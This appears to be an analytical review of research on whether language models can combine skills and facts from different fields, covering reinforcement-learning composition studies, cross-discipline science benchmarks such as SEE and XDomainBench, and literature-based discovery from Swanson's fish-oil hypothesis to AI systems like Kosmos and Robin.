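The comparison is slightly unfair to single-step training, because each combined problem gives practice in several operations, but this can't be the main reason single-step training did worse. In one task, the model had to break a list into parts, process each part and merge the results. All versions of the model did the individual operations almost perfectly, yet the one trained on single steps soon scored nearly zero on the full task as the lists grew longer.

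Practice on short combinations can help with longer ones in ordinary mathematics too. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing maths problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. The researchers trained models on pairs of problems, tested them on chains of three, and averaged their scores over eight attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy after training on separate problems | Accuracy after training on joined pairs |
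|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

### Why mathematical skills combined less well

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *OMEGA*. OMEGA is a set of maths problems that a program generates from 40 templates. In one part of the study, they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on two skills separately, then tested it on problems that needed both.

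After training, the model often solved more than 69% of the single-skill problems, but its accuracy on problems that combined skills usually rose by about 6 percentage points or less. For example, training on the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and on the roots of polynomials gave no improvement on problems that combined the two.

This result partly agrees with Yuan and colleagues' findings. Sun and colleagues trained only on separate skills, which also failed in the string experiment. The two studies differ mainly on what happens when a model practises combinations, which OMEGA didn't test.

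The problems also call for different kinds of combination. In the string task, every function takes a string and returns a string, so each function can use the output of the one before it. The question also states which functions to use and in what order. Sun and colleagues chose problems that a model can't solve by applying one skill after the other.

One of their examples is to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer is x² + 1, because the polynomials factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4). A model that found the real roots of each polynomial, as in training, would get 1 for the first and 2 and −2 for the second. Because these roots are all different, it might conclude that the polynomials share no factor. To get the right answer, it has to apply the idea of a common divisor to polynomials and look for shared factors instead of shared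 roots.

The model also remained weak at some of the individual skills after training. On one kind of pattern-matching problem, its accuracy rose only from 6% to 22%. A model that fails at one skill most of the time will usually fail at problems that combine it with another, so not every low score in OMEGA reflects an inability to combine skills.

Sun and colleagues looked more closely at the two pairs of skills that had combined best, with gains of 7.5 and 15 percentage points. When they replaced one skill in a pair with a related one, the gain shrank considerably. Replacing both often eliminated the gain or made performance worse. They suggest that skills combine well only when they are conceptually close and the model has practised them enough. If that holds outside mathematics, combining facts from distant fields would be hard for models.

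### When there is no success to reward

Later studies disagree about how much help a model needs before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) uses chains of algebra problems in which each result feeds into the next. When the model had first imitated solutions to two-part chains, reinforcement learning greatly improved its accuracy on chains of three to five parts. When it had imitated only solutions to single problems, reinforcement learning did not improve its accuracy, even though it had all the separate skills. The researchers note that this finding is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

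The difficulty of the training problems may explain the difference. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a method that sometimes works. If a model solves a five-part chain once in 1,000 attempts and makes 16 attempts at each problem, only about 1.6% of the problems will produce even one correct attempt to learn from. Yuan and colleagues trained their model on simple combinations, where lucky successes are more likely, whereas the model in *Select and Improve* was trained on longer chains from the start.

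*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. In problems that chain four string functions, reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3%, even after 80 million tokens. Briefly training the model to imitate combined solutions raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50% by the 40-million-token mark. With a smaller set of functions that never change the string's length, accuracy was 48% after imitation and 61% after reinforcement learning.

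*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning gives a model new methods or only makes it choose more often among those it already had. The researchers knew all of the model's pretraining data, which consisted of chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with many more attempts. Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts helped at first, but the gains then levelled off.

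These results suggest that models can learn to build new chains from familiar steps. But the pretraining data already contained chains, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn chaining from isolated facts.

### Finding a chain and carrying it out

A model can fail on a new combination because it doesn't work out which steps to take, or because it makes a mistake in carrying them out. Many of the experiments above test only whether it can follow given steps. The letter puzzles, the string functions and the data-structure problems all supply the steps and their order, so the failures there are mistakes in carrying them out.

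Even small error rates matter in long chains. A model that gets each operation right 95% of the time will complete 30 in a row without a mistake only about 21% of the time. He and colleagues trained their models on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested them on lengths up to 30. The models also had trouble switching from one kind of operation to another, and even more trouble merging separate lines of work. A conclusion that draws on several fields may well require such merging, as when the choice of a material depends on both a chemical result and a cost estimate.

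Models can also abandon a method they are able to use. Sun and colleagues analysed wrong answers that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, gave to problems about the rank of a matrix, which a standard procedure solves. On the easiest problems, calculation made up about 65% of the model's written reasoning. On the hardest, it made up less than 40%, and guesses about the answer took up more of the text. The calculations that remained were more accurate on the harder problems. Newer models may behave differently, but the finding shows that a chain can fail without containing a faulty calculation.

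Other tests require the model to find the chain. In the Countdown game, it has to combine a set of numbers to reach a target, such as making 18 from 2, 3, 4 and 6 with (2 + 4) × (6 − 3). Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that reinforcement learning helped models solve problems with more numbers than in training, using arrangements of operations they had not seen. The models first learned balanced arrangements like the one above. They continued to struggle when most of the operations were on the right, as in 6 + (4 × (3 + 2)), probably because a model writing from left to right has to choose the first number before working out the rest.

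*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports much better transfer in programming. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. Its success rate rose from near zero to 60–70% on combinations of features missing from its training, such as a box that both rotates and moves. The researchers contrast this result with OMEGA's and argue that a programmer can merge two pieces of a simulation without inventing a new line of reasoning. Their model still scored near zero when a problem required a different kind of solution, such as finding a path that repeats perfectly.

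*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) also identifies recognition as crucial. When a prompt contains examples of simple tasks and of a task that combines them, the model has to recognize the combination and then match each skill to the right step.

Questions that cross fields differ in the same way. The question about the Naples summit and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry states the steps needed to answer it. But when a tenant asks whether they must pay to clean up the land behind their workshop, the model has to recognise for itself that the answer may depend on how a particular solvent behaves in soil, as well as on the wording of the lease. The strongest evidence that chaining transfers comes from questions like the Naples one. Neither He and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues tested whether practice on those questions helps a model notice that a fact from another field is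 relevant.

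## How much accuracy is lost when a question spans several fields?

Language models score about 7 percentage points lower on laboratory questions that cross disciplines than on questions within one discipline. Han and colleagues tested 28 models on Science Edge Evaluation (SEE), and the models averaged 38.6% on 602 questions within chemistry, biology or materials science, and 32.0% on 514 questions that involved at least two of these disciplines. SEE presents experimental evidence and usually leaves the model to work out which steps to take, so it is closer to research than a puzzle with stated steps would be. However, the two sets of questions also differ in other ways, so the gap may not be due entirely to crossing disciplines.

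Han and colleagues also counted how many of 17 subfields, such as organic chemistry or genetics, each question involves.

| Subfields in the question | Questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 39.5% |
| 2 | 416 | 39.3% |
| 3 | 458 | 32.7% |
| 4 | 137 | 30.5% |
| 5 | 9 | 42.1% |

The last row covers only nine questions, too few for a reliable average. In the other rows, most of the drop comes between two subfields and three. Adding a second subfield makes almost no difference, which suggests that combining subfields doesn't in itself lower accuracy. Questions with three or four subfield labels may be more technical, and Han and colleagues caution that the number of labels doesn't isolate difficulty.

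### Are the two sets of questions equally hard?

The two sets cover different subjects. Biology supplies 370 of the 602 single-discipline questions, while 346 of the 514 cross-discipline questions combine chemistry with materials science. The study's averages for each discipline and each set, combined with the question counts, give rough estimates of the scores for the main groups.

| Disciplines in the question | Questions | Implied average accuracy |
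|---|---|---|
| Chemistry only | 219 | about 44% |
| Biology only | 370 | about 36% |
| Chemistry and biology | 164 | about 33% |
| Chemistry and materials science | 346 | about 32% |

The calculation assumes that the 13 questions on materials science alone were of average difficulty. The measured loss depends heavily on which single field is used for comparison. Scores on questions that combine chemistry and biology are 11 points lower than on chemistry alone, but only about 3 points lower than on biology alone. The smaller figure is probably fairer, because a question that needs both fields will usually be at least as hard as its harder half. There is no good comparison for chemistry and materials science, because 13 questions are too few to measure how hard materials science is by itself.

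Refusals probably make the accuracy gap between single-discipline and cross-discipline questions look smaller than it is. Claude models declined some questions about viruses and other pathogens, and Han and colleagues counted each refusal as a wrong answer. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 500 of the 1,116 questions. Biology appears in 61% of the single-discipline set but only a third of the cross-discipline set, so refusals probably lowered single-discipline scores more.

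Reading the images may matter more than combining disciplines. Removing the images lowered accuracy by an average of 14.5 points, more than twice the cross-discipline gap. In the typical model, reading images imprecisely was the main cause of a third of the classified errors. The study's two cross-discipline examples combine several kinds of image and require the model to select every correct option and no others. Of the two single-discipline examples, one asks for a short answer and the other for a single choice. Four examples are too few to establish a pattern, but a similar difference across the full sets would lower cross-discipline scores even if models combined the facts perfectly.

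Missing knowledge doesn't seem to be the main problem for the strongest models. Web search raised the score of Gemini 4 Argon, the best model in the study, from 54.9% to 56.1%. GPT-6 Astra went from 53.7% to 53.8% with both search and a tool for running code. Weaker models gained more, so some of their errors probably came from missing facts. Qwen3.8 Flash, for example, rose from 36.6% to 45.5%.

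Han and colleagues report the single-discipline and cross-discipline scores only as averages over all 28 models, so it is unclear whether the newest models lose less accuracy on cross-discipline questions. Their scores by subfield suggest that they may not. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.7% on organic chemistry and 40.4% on organic and polymer materials, a subfield that almost always appears in cross-discipline questions. Gemini 4 Argon scored 61.7% and 46.8%. The gap between these two subfields averaged 14 points over all models, so the newest models are more accurate overall, but their gap is no smaller.

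### Adding fields one at a time

XDomainBench varies the number of fields more systematically. Gong and colleagues built 8,598 sessions from 20 fields, including physics, medicine, law and music. Each session has about six related questions and involves one to four fields. A model succeeds in a session if its recall averages at least 50% across the questions. Recall is the share of the expected answer's words that appear in the model's answer.

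The first two columns of results below are averages for six large models on questions with a definite answer. The last column is the benchmark's difficulty rating for the opening question, from 0 to 1.

| Fields in the session | Successful sessions | Average recall | Rated difficulty of opening question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.7% | 28.8% | 0.391 |
| 2 | 28.1% | 25.8% | 0.492 |
| 3 | 26.7% | 22.5% | 0.538 |
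| 4 | 27.1% | 18.2% | 0.552 |

Session success falls by 11.6 points between one field and four, and 10.6 of those points are lost when the second field is added. This doesn't support Gong and colleagues' claim that the decline accelerates as fields are added. On open-ended questions, success rose from 20.8% with three fields to 27.9% with four. Recall fits the claim somewhat better for the large models, with successive losses of 3.0, 3.3 and 4.3 points. But averaged across all the tested models, the losses are 3.3, 3.9 and 2.2 points, so the decline slows with the fourth field.

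Recall can keep falling while session success stays flat if the extra losses occur in sessions that had already failed. So the two measures don't contradict each other, but neither is good evidence of a general collapse at three or four fields.

The rated difficulty of the opening question also rises most when a second field is added. Gong and colleagues see this as a direct effect of combining fields. They also compared each opening question with the single-field questions it was built from, and found lower accuracy on the combined question, where no earlier mistake could carry over. This comparison is the strongest part of the study because it keeps the source material the same, but a language model wrote the combined question, which may be longer, vaguer or more demanding than the originals for reasons unrelated to crossing fields.

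The mix of questions also changes with the number of fields. Short factual questions make up 57% of the questions in single-field sessions but 13% in four-field sessions, while the share of reasoning questions rises from 8% to 72%. The researchers adjusted their averages for this. Among reasoning questions alone, recall fell from 37.5% with one field to 32.9% with four, a loss of 4.6 points.

Gong and colleagues combined similar fields, even when they added a third and a fourth, so these results provide little evidence about fields that writers seldom discuss together. They used 10 of the 1,140 possible groups of three and 8 of the 4,845 possible groups of four. One possible reason session success stopped falling is that a third field may add little new when it closely resembles the first two.

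### Why the XDomainBench scores are hard to trust

Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, had nearly the same recall as GPT-5.2. Gemma scored 27.3% on questions from one field and 26.3% on questions spanning two, while GPT-5.2 scored 30.8% and 25.9%. With four fields, their scores were almost equal. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, reached 56.4% with one field. These scores probably do not reflect how well the models understand science.

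Scoring answers by counting matching words is probably part of the problem. If the expected answer is "lower activation energy", the answer "higher activation energy" gets 67% recall for matching two of the three words, even though the meaning is reversed. The correct answer "a reduced barrier" would get zero. Recall also doesn't penalise extra words, so a long answer has more chances to include the expected ones. On F1, which penalises extra words, Mixtral's lead over GPT-5.2 nearly disappears (22.4% to 22.0%).

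On multiple-choice questions, accuracy across the tested models fell from 31.8% with one field to 15.2% with four. The questions have four options, so a model that couldn't combine the fields should still score about 25% by guessing. Faulty answer keys, ambiguous options or answers in the wrong format could all explain why accuracy fell below that. Three language models chose the answer keys by majority vote, although human reviewers checked half of the dataset and found problems in only 0.4% of it.

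Gong and colleagues tested whether word matching had caused the decline by having other language models judge the answers by meaning. Average accuracy still fell, from 37.1% with one field to 26.8% with four. The downward trend is therefore more believable than any single score or the ranking of the models. But the judges used the same expected answers as the word matching did, so this check can't detect errors in those expected answers.

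Models were also told to give only the final answer, without intermediate steps. Unless a model reasoned before its visible answer, it had to chain the facts internally. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well the same models could chain facts in writing.

### The same steps in a different field

Another way to study the effect of a field is to keep the reasoning the same and change the knowledge it needs. *ISOSCI* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) does this with 144 pairs of problems. In one pair, the model must find the pressure of 2.0 moles of gas at 300 K in 49.2 litres, then, in a separate problem, the pH of a weak acid with a given concentration and strength. Both problems require the model to recall a formula, insert the numbers and calculate, but the first formula comes from gas physics and the second from acid–base chemistry.

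Each problem in a pair stays within one field, and the pairs test whether a model that can carry out a procedure in one field can also do so in another. Abdaljalil and colleagues used them to study what extra reasoning contributes. In five comparisons, they compared a reasoning model, or a model with its reasoning mode on, with a standard counterpart. They counted a gain when only the reasoning version solved a problem. They attributed gains on both problems in a pair to better reasoning, and a gain on only one to knowledge of that field.

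In 63 of the 69 cases (91.3%) where a pair showed any gain, only one member improved. The researchers conclude that on short scientific problems, extra reasoning mainly helps models retrieve and use knowledge.

The figure doesn't support that conclusion, because chance alone would produce a similar one. The 69 cases contain 75 gains (63 single gains and 6 double ones) among 1,440 chances to gain, a rate p of about 5.2%. If gains fell on problems at random, the share of affected pairs with only one gain would be

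2p(1 − p) / [2p(1 − p) + p²] ≈ 97%

Gains this rare will seldom occur in both members of a pair, whatever causes them. Chance would produce about 2 pairs in which both members gained, and the researchers found 6. This is, if anything, weak evidence that gains carry over between fields, although 4 of the 6 came from a single comparison.

A model also can't gain on a problem that its standard version already solves. If the standard version solves the gas problem but not the acid problem, better reasoning can help only on the acid problem, and the method will count that gain as knowledge. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is an upper bound for this kind of reason.

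Many of the gains may not be real improvements. Turning on reasoning mode produced 21 gains and 20 losses for Qwen3-32B, and 8 gains and 9 losses for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The prompt told every model to think step by step even with reasoning mode off, so the experiment compares two amounts of written reasoning and can't show how the models would perform without any.

The pairs are more useful as evidence that changing the field can affect accuracy even when the steps stay the same. GPT-4o-mini solved 69% of the physics problems and 54% of the earth science problems. This 15-point difference is more than twice SEE's cross-discipline gap, yet no problem required the model to combine fields. The difference may not be due to knowledge alone, because the physics problems came from public tests that models may have seen, while a language model wrote all the earth science ones. The estimate is also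 imprecise, with only about 70 problems in each field. Still, it shows that the choice of subjects could easily produce a gap as large as SEE's.

### Where four-step questions go wrong

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 967 four-step questions and on the separate parts of each one. Every question includes at least one calculation. For example, one asks which political party in the country of *Candida*'s author was founded N years before 1968, where N is the number of three-person committees that can be formed from seven candidates.

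The author is Bernard Shaw, whom the dataset lists as a citizen of Ireland. Seven candidates can form 35 committees, and 35 years before 1968 is 1933, so the answer is Fine Gael. The question draws on literature, mathematics and political history, and the model chooses from four parties.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 55.4% of the full questions right when it answered directly and 73.1% when it chained the facts in writing. GPT-5.4 got 49.2% and 70.8%. Both models are older than the newest ones in SEE, so current systems may do better.

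Gu and colleagues then grouped the questions by how many of the four parts a model got wrong when asked about them separately. Even when a model got all four parts right, it answered only about 60% of the full questions correctly without written steps. Writing out the steps raised this by 21.9 points, to about 82%. Both figures measure a form of composability, but they are inflated by lucky guesses because each question has four options. If models guess at random when they fail to combine the facts, the real rates are closer to 47% and 76%.

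Writing out the steps helped less as models got more parts of a question wrong. With three parts wrong, the benefit was slightly negative, at −0.7 points. Writing out the steps helps a model use facts it has but can't supply the ones it lacks, a limit the researchers call a knowledge floor. Unless a cross-field test also checks the parts, a model that lacks knowledge of one field can therefore appear unable to combine facts from two.

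The table gives the results for each step, averaged across GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to show where the models fail. Each question includes the answers from the earlier steps.

| Step | Accuracy when answering directly | Accuracy with written steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.5% | 93.9% |
| 2 | 87.6% | 95.9% |
| 3 | 86.1% | 92.6% |
| 4 | 66.9% | 79.4% |

Accuracy hardly changes over the first three steps and then falls sharply at the fourth, although Gu and colleagues interpret the results to mean that later steps are inherently more fragile. Mistakes carried over from earlier steps explain only a small part of the fall. When the models didn't write out their steps, they got the fourth one wrong 33.0% of the time using their own earlier answers and 28.3% of the time when given the correct ones.

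The fourth step may be harder because it often involves more work. In the *Candida* example, the model has to subtract 35 from 1968 and then find an Irish party founded in the resulting year. That is two steps, and it combines two separate lines of reasoning. A fairer test of how position affects difficulty would put the same kind of step at different points in the chain.

The researchers may also have made the final step harder by discarding generated questions that at least two of four small models answered correctly. The answer to the last step is also the answer to the whole question, so this filter tends to keep questions with a difficult last step. Gu and colleagues describe the filter when discussing their training set, but it may have shaped the test set too. Qwen3-8B, one of the four small models, scored 25.7% on the test set, almost exactly what guessing would give.

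Gu and colleagues found that models lose accuracy when they combine known facts. They didn't compare chains of facts within one field with chains across several, so their results don't show whether the loss is greater when the facts come from distant fields.

### A test that would isolate rare combinations

To measure how much accuracy models lose on unusual combinations of facts, researchers would need to test the same facts in usual combinations too. For example, in 1994 Naples hosted the G7 summit, and researchers first made the element darmstadtium. In the same year, George Olah won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and Indonesia hosted the summit of the Asia-Pacific group APEC. A question can use either of the first two facts to identify the year and then ask about either of the last two, which makes four possible questions.

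| The question identifies the year by | It asks for that year's | Fields | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First production of darmstadtium | Chemistry laureate | Same | George Olah |
| G7 summit in Naples | Host of the APEC summit | Same | Indonesia |
| G7 summit in Naples | Chemistry laureate | Different | George Olah |
| First production of darmstadtium | Host of the APEC summit | Different | Indonesia |

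Each fact appears once in a same-field question and once in a cross-field question, so if darmstadtium is obscure or Indonesia is easy to guess, both kinds of question are affected. The bridge, the number of steps and the format stay the same, and the length barely changes. A lower average score on the cross-field questions would therefore be much better evidence that combining fields reduces accuracy than the gaps in SEE or XDomainBench are.

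The researchers would first ask the model for each fact separately, in several wordings, and keep only the sets in which it knows all four. They would use open-ended questions instead of multiple choice and accept any correct name as an answer. They would run the test with and without written steps, since a combination might be hard only when the model has to join the facts without writing out the steps.

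Differences between fields would still be mixed up with differences in co-occurrence. The G7 and APEC summits probably appear together in more documents than the G7 summit and George Olah do. With a model whose training text is public, the researchers could calculate the PMI between each starting event and its answer, then look for exceptions, such as same-field pairs that rarely appear together and cross-field pairs that often do.

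Rare co-occurrence would be the likely cause if accuracy followed PMI regardless of field. If cross-field questions were still harder at the same PMI, the distance between the fields would matter in some other way, for instance because writers might seldom chain those kinds of relation, even with other entities. Testing many kinds of bridge would help to separate these explanations, because models have had particular trouble when the bridge is a year.

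To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 6.6 points in one model with accuracy near 50%, the test would need about 900 questions of each kind if every question were treated as independent. Comparing questions within each set of four could reduce that number. Because all the questions specify which facts to look up, the test would measure how well a model joins facts from different fields, not whether it can identify that a second field is relevant.

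## When do true statements from different fields give a true conclusion?

A model can recall two true facts, join them without a mistake and still reach a false conclusion. Test sets like SOCRATES don't reveal this kind of error because they use only relations for which the join always works. For example, if Naples hosted the G7 summit in 1994 and George Olah won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1994, then Olah must have won it in the year of the Naples summit.

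People who combine fields usually look for conclusions that the facts support but don't prove. A pharmacologist may read that a compound lowers the level of a protein in the blood, and that patients with a certain disease have too much of that protein. This gives her a reason to test the compound on those patients, but she doesn't yet know whether it will help them. Composability measures whether a model joins facts, so even a model with perfect composability could be wrong about the compound.

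### Exact relations and tendencies

Chaining the two facts in the Naples question works because each relation gives a definite answer and "1994" means the same thing in both. Identities, orderings and statements without exceptions are equally safe to chain. If Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens, whatever is true of one is true of the other. If a wall is older than a flood and the flood is older than a fire, the wall is older than the fire. If every whale is a mammal and every mammal has lungs, every whale has lungs. In all these cases, it makes no difference how far apart the fields are.

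Tendencies offer no such guarantee. Suppose that ten people report on one night's sleep (the data is invented).

| Person | Took a sedative (A) | Slept over eight hours (B) | Alert in the morning (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes |
| 5 to 10 | no | no | no |

Three of the ten slept over eight hours, but one of the two who took a sedative did, so taking a sedative raises the chance of long sleep from 0.3 to 0.5. Two of the ten were alert, but two of the three long sleepers were, so long sleep raises the chance of alertness from 0.2 to 0.67. Both statements are true. Chaining them means adding up the routes through long and short sleep:

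P(C|A) = P(C|B) × P(B|A) + P(C|not B) × P(not B|A) = 2/3 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/3

The chain predicts that a sedative raises the chance of alertness from 0.2 to 0.33. But neither person who took a sedative was alert, so the true chance is 0.

The chain fails because B doesn't separate A from C, as the formula requires. Among the three long sleepers, the two who took nothing were alert and the one who took a sedative was not. The chain wrongly applies the 2/3 figure for long sleepers in general to those on a sedative. A simple explanation is that sedatives lengthen sleep and also leave people groggy.

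More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this, since a thousand copies of each person would give the same proportions. The two facts would also be the same if person 2 had been alert instead of person 3, but the probability of being alert after a sedative would then be 1/2. So the same premises are compatible with a sedative that helps and one that rules alertness out. To tell which is true, somebody has to observe sedatives and alertness together, or know enough about how sedatives work to rule out the other route. When the facts come from distant fields, the training text is likely to lack direct observations of A with C.

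Statements about causes have the same weakness. If A causes B and B causes C, A may still reduce C by another route.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The best-known attempt to draw new conclusions from separate fields is the work of Don Swanson at the University of Chicago. In 1986, he argued that published science implies conclusions that nobody has drawn, because the premises are in literatures with different readers. He called this "undiscovered public knowledge".

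Swanson's first example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the blood vessels of the fingers narrow so much that blood stops flowing. According to *EpiphaNet*, he found a few reports that patients had unusually viscous (thick) blood and stiff red blood cells. He then searched for papers on those blood properties that did not mention Raynaud's, and learned that fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds that platelet clumping tends to be high in Raynaud's patients and that a fatty acid in fish oil reduces it. Together, these findings suggest that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

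*Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compared 25 articles on what fish oil does to blood with 34 on how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's. Citations did not reveal the connection between the two groups. In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1996), Swanson and Smalheiser called literatures "noninteractive" if neither cites the other and no other article cites them together. They wrote that the aim of joining two such literatures is to point out something that may be worth investigating, not to prove the conclusion.

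Researchers at Albany Medical College soon tested the idea on 32 patients, giving each 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil (*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, 1989). In the fish-oil group, the median time before cold brought on an attack rose from 31 minutes to 47 after six weeks. Fish oil helped patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs by itself, but not those with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease.

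Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, cited the trial as support for his method, but the support is not very strong. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in 5 of 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 who took olive oil. They report a p-value of 0.05, but a two-sided exact test on the same counts gives about 0.16, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers' stated reason for the trial also differed slightly from Swanson's. They expected fish oil to improve how blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood, and the trial didn't establish that any benefit came from thinner blood.

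### How often such hypotheses survive

Swanson and Smalheiser reviewed their first ten years of work, which had produced seven hypotheses.

| Year | Proposed link | Outcome reported by 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome | A trial found a benefit |
| 1988 | Magnesium deficiency and migraine | More than 12 groups found a deficiency in patients or a benefit from magnesium |
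| 1990 | Arginine and somatomedin C, a growth factor | Medical researchers proposed a trial |
| 1994 | Dietary magnesium and neurological disease | None |
| 1995 | Indomethacin and harm in Alzheimer's disease | None |
| 1995 | Oestrogen and Alzheimer's disease, through antioxidant activity | None |
| 1996 | Phospholipases, a group of enzymes, and sleep | None |

The two researchers reported that two of their seven hypotheses had support from patients and that none had failed. Neither figure gives a success rate. The last four hypotheses were at most two years old, so there had been little time to test them, and the researchers had chosen all seven because they looked promising. Measuring a success rate would require following every hypothesis a method proposes, including the dull ones.

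The number of competing candidates suggests that the rate without expert selection would be low. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranks everything that shares links with Raynaud's by the number of those links. Fish oil comes 1,025th, and magnesium comes 166th on a similar list for migraine. Ranking by a measure related to PMI puts them lower, at 1,512th and 458th. Some of the higher entries were already known to be related to the disease, and others may be good ideas that nobody has tested. Still, if fish oil is a good answer, counting shared links is a poor way to find it.

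Gordon and Lindsay (1996) reproduced the fish oil discovery with computer searches of MEDLINE, a database of published medical articles. This is good evidence that the connection was present in the literature, but they knew what they were looking for, unlike someone who starts with only Raynaud's.

### What a short statement leaves out

A model that has learned a field's results as short statements may have lost the details that determine whether two results fit together. The most basic problem is that one word can have two meanings. Swanson and Smalheiser built a program that listed the words shared by two sets of article titles, and a person then judged which words marked a real link. They wrote that "unruly problems of meaning" were a serious obstacle to automating more of the work.

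True statements from different fields can give a false conclusion if they use the same word in different senses. For example, magnesium can inhibit spreading depression in the brain's cortex, and spreading depression may play a part in migraine. Here "depression" means a wave of reduced electrical activity, not low mood, but a program that matches words could use it to connect magnesium research with psychiatry. A language model can use the surrounding text and will probably avoid this mistake. Terms with overlapping meanings are harder. "Stress" can mean a hormonal response in one paper and a questionnaire score in another, and a sentence that joins the two papers may read well despite the difference.

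A finding may also hold only for a certain dose or method. In the arginine hypothesis, infused arginine makes the body release growth hormone, which raises somatomedin C, so arginine taken by mouth may raise it too. But an infusion delivers arginine straight into the blood, while a swallowed dose must first pass through the gut and liver. If a model has learned only that arginine releases growth hormone, it is missing the word "infused", which shows where the chain is weak.

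The same problem arises when a statement is true of only some patients. In the Albany trial, fish oil helped one group of people with Raynaud's, but there was no evidence that it helped the other. Many people with scleroderma, a disease that hardens the skin, have Raynaud's. A doctor who combined that fact with the statement "fish oil helps Raynaud's patients" would recommend fish oil to the kind of patient who didn't benefit.

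Two chains of facts link indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, to Alzheimer's disease, and they point to opposite conclusions. Clinical and population studies had suggested that the drug might protect against the disease. Swanson and Smalheiser found an indirect link through another of the drug's effects, which could make patients' cognitive problems worse. Every fact in both chains may be true, but the overall result depends on which effect is larger, and that information is in neither chain.

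Other joins depend on an unstated assumption. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system of the same name that spends up to 12 hours reading papers and analysing data, then writes reports. The system examined chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and found signs that the brain was recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. To rule out that the brain was making new ones instead, it checked whether nucleotide levels rose and fell with those of their raw materials. They didn't, so it concluded that the brain was recycling them.

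This argument assumes that the amount of a substance shows how fast the body is making it. But a bath can stay at the same level whether the tap and drain are both barely open or both fully open. As Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge, settling this would require measuring flow over time, which the dataset didn't include. That step of the argument therefore didn't establish recycling as the explanation, though it may well be right, since the scientists who collected the data also favoured it.

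### Language models that propose new links

Mitchener and colleagues, who developed Kosmos, asked experts to check 102 statements from three of its reports. The experts judged 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis to be accurate, 82.1% of those based on papers, and 57.9% of those that combined the two.

The percentages imply that only 19 of the 102 statements combined sources and that 11 of them were accurate, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 80%. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because a combined statement can inherit errors from either part. If each one relied on one analysis and one paper, with independent errors, about 70% would have two accurate parts (0.855 × 0.821). On that assumption, roughly 82% of the statements with two accurate parts would combine them correctly. This rough estimate suggests that mistakes in combining the parts add to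 the errors in the parts themselves, but Mitchener and colleagues don't say how many of the statements combined different fields.

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, independently audited three hypotheses that Kosmos proposed about radiation biology, comparing each with results from randomly chosen genes. One hypothesis was that cells whose DNA-repair genes are more active before irradiation respond more strongly through p53, a protein that helps to control damaged cells. This is plausible because p53 needs signals from the systems that detect damage. But across four types of cell, the correlation was negative, and 76% of random sets of five genes gave a correlation at least as strong.

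Nusrat and Nusrat count that hypothesis as false. Four cell types are too few to refute it, so "unsupported" would be fairer. They rated a 12-gene set for predicting the return of prostate cancer as uncertain, because it ranked patients better than most random gene sets did but didn't separate high-risk from low-risk patients unusually well.

Their clear success involved a gene called CDO1. Its activity before irradiation predicted how strongly a group of other genes responded in 16 types of breast cancer cell, with a correlation of 0.70. Only 39 of 10,000 random genes did as well. However, the audit used the same data Kosmos had found the pattern in. If Kosmos picked CDO1 after comparing many genes, we would expect it to stand out in that dataset even if it had no real effect. Testing the prediction on new cells would be much better.

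*Robin* (Ghareeb and Chang, 2025) describes a system that looked for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The system proposed helping a layer of cells at the back of the eye to absorb debris, and then suggested ripasudil, a drug already in clinical use. The system's developers say nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease, and they report that laboratory experiments validated the candidate.

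The argument has the same form as Swanson's, with a cell process linking the drug to the disease. Laboratory work can show that the drug changes the process, but only a trial in patients can show whether that change would preserve sight. So I wouldn't count ripasudil as a discovered treatment yet, though it is a more advanced candidate than an untested hypothesis.

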